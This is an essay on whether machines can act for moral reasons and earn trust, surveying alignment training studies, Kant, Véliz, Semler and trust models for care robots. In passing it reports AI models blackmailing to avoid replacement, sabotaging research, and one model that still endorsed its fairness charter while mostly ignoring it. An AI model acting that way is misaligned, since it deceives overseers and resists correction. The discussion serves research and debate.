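OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result. One model was trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose well, and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. The differences between the models mostly disappeared after further training in reasoning, and both did about equally well in realistic tests of agents. The method differed from Li and colleagues' in that the documents didn't explain a specification and weren't followed by training on examples of good conduct.

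Rewards can improve a model's behavior broadly without any preparatory documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model at OpenAI for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. It did better than a comparable model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Even when the researchers rewarded these traits only in conversations about health, the model became less deceptive in other areas. Varied practice at behaving well may therefore teach a model some of what it would learn from explanations.

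### When later training pulls the other way

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves well, and later training can reward something else. Baines and colleagues built an imaginary world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that allocates work fairly, regardless of cost. It then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

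The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the charter. A model that had read the same documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so anyone who had only talked to it would have thought that fairness still guided its choices.

The documents also helped only partly with the two of the charter's seven clauses that they covered but the examples never showed. The largest model followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. That is an improvement, but 53% would be a poor record for a human carer who had read the house rules.

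Training on reasons may still make good behaviour last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3 models on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst, the model trained only on conversations lost 88% of its improvement, and the one trained on the documents first lost 39%. They ran this comparison only once.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared three versions of a small constitution. One gave bare rules, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the last derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Once later training rewarded breaking the rules, which version the model had been given made little difference. This is a reason not to rely on explanations to withstand such rewards. But the last version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's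 trust, which is a strange reason to give. We can't tell from this experiment whether better reasons would have held up better.

### Learning reasons and acting on them

On balance, the evidence favours teaching reasons together with examples, but a model taught this way may not learn as people do. A child usually learns why threats are wrong partly by being frightened or seeing a friend frightened. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to imitating this when they trained models on about 12,000 stories in which AI characters set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, with narration of the characters' inner lives. Adding the stories reduced misconduct further. But the training procedure treated the stories like any other text and wasn't designed to give the models the fear or calm that the stories describe.

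These experiments bear mainly on whether a machine can share people's reasons, and only indirectly. A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle may be responding to the harm it would do him, or it may have learned that an AI called Claude doesn't do such things. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had another name, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

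The model's written reasoning can't settle the matter, because it may leave out what produced the choice. A better check is to vary the moral considerations in a scenario, as tests of moral competence do. In the honeypot scenarios, the right choice is always to refrain, so a model that refrains whenever a scenario looks like a trap can score as well as one that understands why blackmail is wrong. Researchers could add scenarios in which a similar-looking act is right. If a care model avoids blackmail because it would harm someone, it should keep its client's dementia private when disclosing it would only give the model leverage, but tell paramedics about it when he has fallen on the ice.

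## Whether a machine can act morally without feeling or consciousness

Some philosophers would deny that a care model acts morally even if it passed every test of this kind, changing what it does whenever the morally relevant facts change. In their view, nothing can matter to a machine that feels nothing, so it can't have moral reasons. If they are right, a machine needs at least one part of the human mechanism, feeling, before it can share human reasons.

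### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of how someone can do the right thing without acting morally. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everyone else. A reputation for honesty is good for business, so the shopkeeper may be honest only for profit. If so, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and Kant gives him no moral credit. Kant would give none to the carer either, if she rings the daughter only to get back to her own crossword.

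Kant thought the right motive was duty, not a warm feeling. He imagines a kind man whose own grief has wiped out his sympathy for other people, but who still makes himself help them because it is his duty. Kant says the man's help has real moral worth only now that he gives it from duty. A machine would therefore not fail Kant's test just because it lacked sympathy.

Kant held that moral agents impose the moral law on themselves, and a machine whose goals come from a company may not do this. He also believed that people respond to duty through a feeling of respect, which reason itself produces. He later wrote that someone with no capacity for moral feeling would be "morally dead". Both sides of the debate about machines can find support in Kant.

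### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise to them, but it would never feel pity or guilt.

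Véliz thinks a machine could not act morally without feeling. Moral agents act on considerations they care about, and she argues that only beings who can feel pleasure and pain care about anything. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but Véliz doubts that the woman's pain is its reason for moving, since it has never felt pain. A moral agent does not need to have felt every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know roughly what pain is like. Véliz writes that for a machine with no such experience, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their importance. That fairly describes the care robot that gave autonomy and safety a weight of 0.4 each.

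Some of Véliz's other evidence is out of date. She wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But a language model that warns about ice will often change its advice when someone tells it the ice has melted. Véliz could reply that the model still doesn't care whether anyone slips. Her case would then depend on the claim that caring requires feeling, rather than on anything algorithms fail to do.

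Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and managers of harmful ones will escape blame. That is a good reason to keep blaming designers and managers, but it is little evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents, because a company can share the blame for an employee's actions even though the employee is a moral agent.

Raffaele Rodogno (2016) argues that a machine without moral emotions could not fully grasp what "wrong" means. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) recounts Rodogno's analogy of a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can reach most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people do, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why some colours calm people, because that depends on how the colours look. Similarly, he argues, someone who had never felt guilt or indignation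 would miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

### A soldier's motives

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) applied similar ideas to weapons that choose their own targets. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they considered existing objections contingent, since a future weapon might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove.

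The first argument is that nobody can program moral judgement because it does not reduce to a list of rules. This is a serious problem for a robot with hand-written rules. It is less of a problem for a language model, because its program consists of rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody has to write morality down as rules to build it.

In their second argument, Purves and his colleagues grant that a weapon might decide as well as a good soldier. They imagine a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but most of us would still object to sending him. A weapon has no hatred, but they argue that it has no good reasons for killing either, much like a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations. They think this objection is serious but could be outweighed, for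 example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Real armies also contain soldiers who act for bad reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) considers the original argument unsound. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had defended the original argument, acknowledges that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. The example of the racist soldier shows that bad motives can make a lawful killing worse, but not that having no motive does the same or that machines can't have good motives.

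Another objection is that machine ethics copies the results of moral thinking and leaves out the thinking. In Wallach and Allen's account of functional morality, a machine behaves as if it made ethical decisions. Critics argue that this approach commits engineers to the disputed view that patterns in people's judgements are enough to settle what is right. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants tended to favour people of higher social status. A car that followed this pattern would match many people's answers, but nobody would have justified saving an executive before a homeless man.

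Patterns can also fail when motives change. In an example from Jonathan Dancy, a driver injures a woman and visits her in hospital to make amends. We approve, until we learn that he hopes to seduce her away from her partner. A machine that had learned "visit the people you injure" would overlook his motive. The remedy is for the machine to respond to the reasons behind the pattern and to be able to defend its choices. The objection does not show that it would have to feel anything to do so.

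### Giving a machine something to lose

Some scientists agree that caring requires something like feeling and want to build machines that have it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as temperature and energy within safe limits. They see feelings as a mind's record of how well this process is going. They propose robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors, so that what happens to a robot is good or bad for the robot itself. Their two provisional rules for a well-behaved robot are to feel good and to feel empathy.

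Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warn in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that a machine that can work out what people feel, but is not affected by those feelings, could behave like a sociopath. They recommend making machines vulnerable and giving them empathy based on that vulnerability.

Naoto Yoshida and Man (2024) tested a simple version with simulated agents that had to maintain their own energy. In designs of this kind, the program can calculate an agent's need and its reward like this:

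need = (target energy − actual energy)²

reward = need before acting − need after acting

In three small simulated worlds, Yoshida and Man found that agents learned to help a partner when the partner's distress affected their own well-being, but not when they could merely observe the partner's state. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent's need is the square of its shortfall from a target of 100 units, and one agent has 90 units while its partner has 40. If the first agent gives its partner 5 units, its own need rises from 100 to 225, so it gets a reward of −125 and learns not to share. But the partner's need falls from 3,600 to 3,025. If the first agent's reward also includes that improvement of 575, its total reward for sharing is 450.

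This shows that knowing about someone's need isn't enough to motivate help, but it doesn't show that feeling is necessary. The agents' distress was a number, and there is no reason to think they felt it. They also didn't need to be vulnerable to help, since a designer could reward an agent based only on its partner's energy. The helper robot that pointed its companion to the right button had no needs of its own. Vulnerability might still help a machine recognize harm in situations its designers never considered. It could also give the machine a reason to protect itself at other people's expense, like the models that resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

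### What psychopaths know

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, seem to provide a natural test of whether moral action requires feeling. Many are intelligent and can say what others consider wrong. Véliz cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that people with psychopathy are not full moral agents because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. She concludes that greater intelligence would not turn a machine into a moral agent.

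Elisa Aaltola (2014) distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which involves feeling it too. On her account, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. She infers that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Jeanette Kennett (2002) had used autism to argue the opposite, that people can be conscientious moral agents without empathy. Both arguments depend on broad generalisations about autistic people, who vary a great deal.

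Experiments on whether psychopaths can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention have had mixed results. James Blair (1995) asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders whether various acts would still be wrong if an authority allowed them. Most people say that hitting someone would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The psychopaths tended to treat both kinds of act as wrong whatever the authority said. They may not have seen the difference, or they may have wanted to look reformed. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed much of that incentive by telling 109 offenders in advance how many acts on a list most people considered wrong even without a rule against them. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at identifying those acts.

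Psychopaths do not always lack affective empathy. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands being hurt or caressed. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Psychopaths may therefore have the ability but seldom use it.

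Like some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, many psychopaths seem to know moral norms better than they follow them. Lack of feeling probably contributes to this, but they also often plan badly and act on impulse. Semler notes that such failures of self-control might explain their conduct, or that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. Psychopaths are also conscious, so studying them can't show what happens to morality without consciousness. A psychopath who cheats a pensioner also wants the money, whereas a machine could lack affective empathy without having any such desire.

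### Four abilities without consciousness

Semler accepts that a moral agent needs information to be available for memory and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness. But she argues that four abilities central to moral agency do not require phenomenal consciousness.

The first is *action*. On the standard theory, someone acts intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Semler argues that these states needn't feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but that belief normally doesn't feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the board needn't feel any sensation of wanting it. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect and not the desire itself.

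The second is *having moral concepts*. Semler answers Rodogno that the blind woman has the concept of red, even if she can't make every inference that sighted people make with it, and that she can still learn that blue calms people and why. Pain is a harder case, because the feeling seems central to the concept. But we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when someone else is hurt. A machine could know how pain changes what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the machine to work out its obligations.

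The third is *responsiveness to moral reasons*. If a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander, he has to notice this, count it against taking that route, and be able to choose differently because of it. Véliz says that an agent must also feel the pull of such a reason. Semler grants that people often do, and that feelings help them notice what matters and act quickly. But people sometimes decide without feeling any pull, or against the strongest one, and we still credit them with acting for reasons.

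The fourth is *moral understanding*. Someone could follow a perfect moral rulebook without understanding it. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which understanding why something is wrong means being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and draw the right conclusions in similar cases. These abilities require reasoning but not feeling. Semler also points out that we understand moral matters far beyond our own experience. Someone who has been sad can't assume she knows what depression is like. We can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing how its suffering feels.

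Everyone in these examples is conscious, an obvious weakness that Semler acknowledges when discussing understanding. Perhaps, as Véliz believes, we understand an octopus's suffering only because we have felt some pain ourselves. Semler can't produce a counterexample, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She argues instead that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how a little experience of pain could help someone understand wrongs as different as disloyalty and unfairness.

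Semler imagines a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but isn't conscious. It has hurt someone, can explain why that was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible. Véliz would say that it only makes the sounds of an explanation. The example doesn't settle their disagreement, because much of what they disagree about is whether the zombie has beliefs and reasons at all.

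### Wanting other people to be well

Even if a machine had all four abilities, it might have no motive to use them. Véliz agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. People also need passions, and when they imagine hurting someone, the memory of pain holds them back.

Semler answers that if people could be motivated only by feeling good or avoiding guilt, every good deed would be an attempt to improve the doer's own experiences. Few philosophers believe that. People sometimes help because it is right, or for the sake of the person they help. If desires need not involve feeling, a machine could want others to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people, since it wouldn't enjoy getting what it wanted for itself. Yoshida and Man's agents make this reply more plausible, because a number was enough to make them help. But Véliz would question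 whether such a number amounts to a desire.

A critic might also say that Semler has described an impressive imitation of a moral agent, not a genuine one. Semler replies that the critic must name what else genuine agency requires and show that it depends on consciousness. If the critic answers that only conscious actions count, much of what people do without thinking would not count as moral action. Semler admits that this argument will not persuade philosophers who base responsibility on emotions such as guilt and resentment.

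I find her case strongest for responsiveness to reasons, which researchers can test without knowing whether a machine feels anything.

 It is weaker for understanding, where everything depends on how much we ask of the word.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) loosen the criteria for moral agency so that machines can meet them. For them, an agent is a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A care robot that learned from its visits would qualify, even without beliefs, desires or feelings. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality". They separate accountability, which requires only that the agent be the source of the good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the right mental states.

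Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already means holding it responsible. Their definition is useful for tracing harm to its source, but a robot could meet it without responding to any moral consideration. Semler keeps the stricter criteria and argues that a machine without consciousness could meet them. But in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that the AI systems of the time lacked beliefs and desires and had only minimal moral competence.

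### The mechanic and the commander

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that even if a machine became a moral agent, we should sometimes prefer a human for a job that both could do equally well. This preference might seem unfair, but Semler argues that some roles require more than moral agency.

The thesis compares two cases. In one, a mechanic must decide whether to move a customer up the queue because she needs to get home to her sick cat. In the other, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks an artificial moral agent would be acceptable as the mechanic but not as the commander, even if it weighed everything as well as a person would.

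Semler traces the difference to two things a machine without consciousness would lack. The first is moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. She assumes that this requires consciousness, though some philosophers disagree. Without moral status, the machine could wrong us but we could not wrong it, so it would have to sacrifice itself to spare a person even a minor violation of their rights. The second is felt emotion. The machine could know that a broken promise upsets people, and count that against breaking one, but it would never feel betrayed or ashamed.

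A machine's lack of feeling or consciousness limits the relationships people could have with it. If Bert only pretends to love Ernie, Ernie doesn't have the relationship he thinks he has, however well Bert behaves. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, often know that it feels nothing and love it all the same. Semler accepts that their love is real and may do them good, but thinks friendship and romance require both sides to feel something. She believes soldiers and their commander also need to feel that they are in it together.

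Responsibility would change too. After an oil spill, a company can pay compensation, admit fault and reform its procedures. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess (2017) argue that a company can in this way do everything guilt does. Semler agrees that this can make it responsible, but points out that people often want someone to feel terrible about the spill, which the company as such can't do. The same would be true of an artificial commander who sent a soldier to her death for no good reason. We could reprogram or destroy it, and since it would have no welfare or rights, Semler thinks we could even "punish" it for things it hadn't done, though that would hardly be punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more favorable to blaming machines. It argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones need to interpret human blame and respond appropriately.

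Semler's view faces a difficulty because some human commanders feel very little. If a commander ought to feel the weight of such decisions, a numb human is also unsuited to the job. Semler could accept this, and doing so would help her answer the charge that she prefers humans merely for being human. But armies don't usually test their officers for remorse, so either they neglect something important or felt emotion matters less in this role than she supposes.

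Many jobs fall between the mechanic's and the commander's. Semler would exclude artificial jurors because she thinks defendants should be judged by people who could one day be tried themselves. She would allow an artificial doctor for a single screening, but thinks a patient in long treatment may have reason to want a doctor who can feel how serious the illness is. Caring for a man with dementia can involve both kinds of work. His daughter might be content for a machine to decide when to remind him about his pills, but still want a person with him when he asks where his wife has gone.

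## What trust requires of a machine's process

The daughter of the man with dementia has to decide whether to leave him with a care robot on winter afternoons. She may feel at ease because it has a pleasant voice, or uneasy because of films she has seen about robots, but she can't judge from either feeling whether she has good grounds for leaving him.

### Kant's neighbours

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine is the kind of thing anyone can trust. Much of the debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separates trust from reliance. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will. People who trust someone give that person the chance to harm them, do not expect that person to take it, and can feel betrayed if it happens. Kant's neighbours, by contrast, relied on his habits, which were so regular that they used him as a clock. If he had slept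 in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were not counting on his good will towards them.

People can rely on others without trusting them. Baier's example is a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

Baier thought it was reasonable to trust others only if we have good grounds for confidence in their good will, or at least lack good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. A care robot has trouble meeting even the weaker condition. It bears the client no ill will, but if it feels nothing, his daughter has good grounds for expecting indifference.

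Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Ryan accepts that people can be confident that AI will do something, believe it is competent, and be vulnerable if it fails, just as when they trust a person. But on the accounts of trust that Ryan favours, the trusted party must also be able to betray us, and must act from good will or from a commitment to what it owes us. Ryan thinks AI fails these conditions because it has no emotions and can't be held responsible. Some theorists drop these conditions and treat trust as a prediction about what someone will do, but Ryan regards that as reliance, not trust. Ryan was responding to experts advising the European Commission, who wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy as well as the people behind it. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy lets those people avoid responsibility.

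If trust requires good will, and good will has to be felt, a trustworthy machine would need to feel, as people do. If trust requires only a commitment to meeting one's obligations to others, the machine might need only to share people's reasons, provided Semler is right that it could respond to moral reasons without feeling.

More recent work is still divided on the question. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) distinguishes whether people can trust a robot from whether the robot is trustworthy, and concludes that people should not trust social robots for now.

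### Trust without good character

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh questions this debate's starting point. He thinks people seldom assess someone before deciding to trust them. They already trust the people they live among, and usually notice this trust only when something goes wrong. According to Ryan, Coeckelbergh holds that robots can support "virtual trust" if people experience them as something like another person, whatever is going on inside the robots. Ryan calls this misplaced trust.

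Coeckelbergh's account fits the client well. He will probably take the robot's arm on the stairs without forming any opinion of it, as he takes the carer's. But the account explains how trust arises better than it explains when trust is deserved. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, notes that displays of certain emotions are a reliable sign of trustworthiness in people. We read these displays the same way when an AI system produces them, which can mislead us. Sweeney (2023) concludes that trust in a social robot, unlike trust in a person, must rest on an independent judgement of the product's reliability.

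*Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* defends trust in machines against such doubts. It proposes that people first build an empathic relationship with a machine, then come to see it as a kind of other with a mind, and trust it on that basis. The daughter would still need to know whether the empathy was well placed.

She can find more help in a dispute about military robots. In *Robots, Trust and War* (2011), Thomas Simpson argued that an army of robots could not win over civilians in a war against insurgents. He thought the most important kind of trust depends on the other's good character, which robots lack. If robots ever acquired it, they would matter morally as human soldiers do, so sending them to war in our place would still endanger someone who matters.

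One critic replies that trust seldom depends on character. Villagers rarely know a foreign soldier well enough to judge his character, and he may behave perfectly only because his officers would punish him otherwise. The villagers can more easily judge whether he does what his role requires. Good character can even weaken their trust, since a conscientious soldier may refuse to shoot the insurgents they expect him to shoot. The critic also sees no reason why values-based behaviour must arise in robots the way it does in people.

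Much everyday trust seems to depend on roles. A customer trusts a pharmacist to hand over the right pills without knowing how she treats her family. But if his two prescriptions are dangerous together, he also expects her to notice and ring the doctor without being asked. She can do this because she understands what her job is for. If a robot has filled its role well only on ordinary days, we don't yet know whether it would do the same.

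### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two kinds of trust that soldiers need. The kind suited to equipment such as a rifle depends only on how predictable and reliable it is, while the other kind depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these thin and thick trust. Thin trust is knowing what the other will do in familiar conditions, whereas a soldier with thick trust knows the reasons for a comrade's actions and so has some idea of what the comrade will do in a situation that their training never covered.

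Roff and Danks think that weapons able to choose targets and adapt their plans are hard for soldiers to trust. These weapons may do something new even in familiar surroundings, so soldiers can't predict them as they predict a rifle. They also have no human beliefs or desires, so soldiers can't understand them as they understand each other. More autonomy therefore tends to mean less trust, at least in the near future. The slides list three possible remedies and suggest that armies may need them all. A specialist could handle the weapon, as handlers work with military dogs. The whole unit could train with it, perhaps on low-stakes missions first. Armies could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone understands them and what they are for.

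A good dog handler knows what will distract the dog and what it will ignore, without having to suppose that it reasons about the mission as he does. Thick trust in a machine therefore seems to require that people can find out what it responds to, but not that it goes through the same steps they do.

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that trusting a system in a surprising situation requires knowing what it prioritises and what actions are open to it. He adds that AI developers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular settings, but less good at building ones that recognise when the setting has changed. A care robot could have excellent priorities and still fail to recognise that a pavement that was safe in June may be icy in January.

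### Counting shared values

Knowing what a burglar values is no reason to give him the keys. To justify trust, the other's values also have to be acceptable to the person who trusts. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, turn this thought into a formula. Their model has one term for each of Roff and Danks's kinds of trust:

trust = α × trust from past behaviour + β × trust from knowledge of the other

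The weights α and β set how much each term counts. If two agents have never dealt with each other, the first term is zero. For the second, the simplest version counts values:

trust from shared values = values both hold − the truster's values that the other's values oppose

Suppose the daughter cares about safety, autonomy, privacy and honesty on her father's walks. A company has built its robot to promote safety, autonomy, low cost and data collection. Two of these values match hers and one, data collection, conflicts with privacy, so her trust in the robot is 2 − 1 = 1.

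The model also covers agents that choose other agents on someone's behalf. For example, the robot might have to pick a volunteer to walk with the client. This time the daughter cares about safety, autonomy, privacy and punctuality, and the robot cares about safety and autonomy. One volunteer cares only about autonomy, and the other only about privacy and punctuality. A "cautious" robot counts the values it shares with both the daughter and the volunteer, and picks the first volunteer by 1 to 0. A "bold" robot counts every value the volunteer shares with either the daughter or the robot, and picks the second by 2 to 1. Neither volunteer cares about safety, but the formula gives that no more weight than a lack of concern for punctuality.

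Chhogyal and colleagues assume that the more values two agents share, the more they should trust each other. If the daughter cares about autonomy, safety and privacy, she shares all three values with the care robot that chose by a weighted sum, but only two with the one that chose by a safety rule, because that rule ignores privacy. By their assumption she should trust the first robot more, but that robot let her father out alone on the ice when the carer was across town. Chhogyal and colleagues suggest adding a ranking of values in future. This would help, but a ranking would not show whether a high score on one value can make up for a dangerously low score on another.

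Shared values also don't help unless they govern what the other agent does. The model's designers assume that an agent's actions advance every relevant value it holds, and they admit this is a strong assumption. People often fail to act on their values, and the language model that assigned crews to trading voyages still endorsed its charter when it had mostly stopped following it.

The truster must also be able to learn the other's values. In the model, programmers write each agent's values explicitly and every other agent can see them. Chhogyal and colleagues call this assumption strong too, and suggest using an agent's beliefs about another's values instead. But then the truster needs good evidence for those beliefs, and what the other says about its values may not be enough, since a con artist will claim to share his victim's values.

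Baier describes another way trust can fail, even between people who want the same things. A babysitter decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He may mean well, but he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. A robot that shares the daughter's concern for her father's health might overstep in the same way by pouring away his whisky. To deserve her trust, it would have to respect the limits of its job as well as her values.

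### Does trust call for moral machines?

Some machine ethicists argue that robots should be able to reason morally because the public will then trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject this argument in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They argue that how to earn trust depends on whom or what the public is supposed to trust, and that none of the measures they propose requires a robot that reasons about ethics. If the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, engineers should open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they should adopt a code of conduct. If it is the way companies develop robots, companies can use standards and certificates to assure the public, as food companies do with Fairtrade labels.

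Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also accuse machine ethicists of inconsistency for saying that complex robots need moral reasoning because nobody can predict what they will do, and then asking the public to trust these robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather restrict where unpredictable machines operate. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but its moves harm nobody because all it can do is play Go. People can also keep the moral decisions for themselves. For example, a system called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports what it finds, and a human operator decides what to do.

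Roff and Danks's distinction offers an answer to the charge of inconsistency. We can be sure of what a friend will try to protect even when she surprises us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves allow that we might trust unpredictable people. But the answer works for a machine only if someone can establish what the machine protects.

Restricting the context is harder in a home than on a Go board. In one of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape from her violent partner by car, but a breathalyser stops the engine from starting. The example is meant to show how difficult it is for a device to tell use from misuse, but the breathalyser does no moral reasoning. It applies a safety rule in a situation where doing so may get her killed. A device that could consider her reasons might do better, although any drunk driver could make up a story. An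 override that starts the car and alerts the police might work as well, without any moral reasoning in the machine.

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers (2018) makes a more positive case for moral machines. Societies prosper through cooperation, which needs trust. Social norms, from driving on the right to keeping promises, encourage people to be trustworthy, so robots that share our roads and homes will have to follow them too. Since rules have exceptions and many decisions are urgent, Kuipers recommends combining fast, learned responses with slower deliberation and further learning.

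Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept most of this and call the result a safe robot. The dispute is about exceptions. A safe robot is enough if designers can foresee them or a person can step in. Otherwise, the robot has to respond to the moral considerations itself. But then the nature of the job justifies building a moral machine, and the public's need for trust adds little to that justification. People still need evidence that the machine reasons well once it is built.

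### What the daughter could check

Several kinds of evidence and protection could justify leaving her father with the robot, and none of them requires the robot to reason through the same steps as a person or by the same mechanism.

The simplest is a *track record* in the same conditions. Suppose the robot has supervised 1,000 walks without an accident. If the walks were alike and independent, and the chance of an accident on each was p, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)^1000. This drops below 5% once p is above about 0.3%, so the true risk is probably no higher than that. But if only 20 of those walks were on ice, the same calculation rules out only risks above about 14%, or one icy walk in seven. A track record protects against common failures in conditions the robot has already met, but not against rare failures or failures in new conditions, and it counts for less after each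 software update. Unlike human carers, identical robots can pool their records, though they also share the same faults.

*Inspection or proof* of the decision procedure can cover situations that have never arisen. An engineer who reads the weighted sum can see that it will open the door when help is far away. The procedure may still work from false information or bad values. In the interview with Increment, Danks mentions pieces of tape on a stop sign that cause some self-driving cars to misread it as a speed limit sign. A proof about the car's decisions would not reveal that problem. Engineers also can't yet read a language model's decision procedure in this way.

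Explanations that people can check help expose false beliefs and right choices made for the wrong reasons. If a robot's log shows that it let a client go outside because the pavement was dry, his daughter can check the weather report. A language model's explanation of its own choice may leave out what produced that choice, so somebody has to test it by changing the facts and running the case again. An explanation may also come too late to prevent harm, such as after the client has fallen.

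*Limits* on what the robot may do protect the client whatever the cause of a bad decision. The company could fit a door lock that needs a carer's approval to open whenever a separate thermometer shows that it is freezing outside. For weapons, Danks similarly wants a person to decide whether each mission goes ahead. He prefers this to an off switch because the enemy would try to press it. The robot can still do harm within its limits, such as by telling the neighbours about the client's illness. Limits can also cause harm, as a locked door does in a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. The daughter need not mind this, because she has to trust the robot less when it can do less.

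Finally, there should be *people who answer for the robot*. Danks says that in modern Western armies, the person who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible if it goes wrong, which gives armies a strong reason not to use weapons they don't trust. A care company that has to pay for accidents also has a reason to test its robots on ice and repair known faults. Accountability protects against neglect and gives the family some recourse, but it can't undo a broken hip, and it achieves little if the person blamed has no power to change the software.

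Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, propose judging care robots by "sociotechnical trust" in teams of humans and robots. They accept that robots can't take part in some personal aspects of care, but think robots can still be useful. Under this approach, the daughter could look for good will in the carer on call and reliability in the robot.

These protections can fail together. Suppose the robot's sensor reports a dry pavement on an icy afternoon. The decision procedure works exactly as the engineers proved it would, and the log accurately records the false reading. The robot's long record includes hardly any icy days. The lock still holds, because it has a separate thermometer, and the carer is prompted for approval. If she is busy with another client and approves the walk without looking outside, he goes out on the ice, and the only protection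 left is holding someone responsible afterwards.

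## How people's trust responds to the way a machine decides

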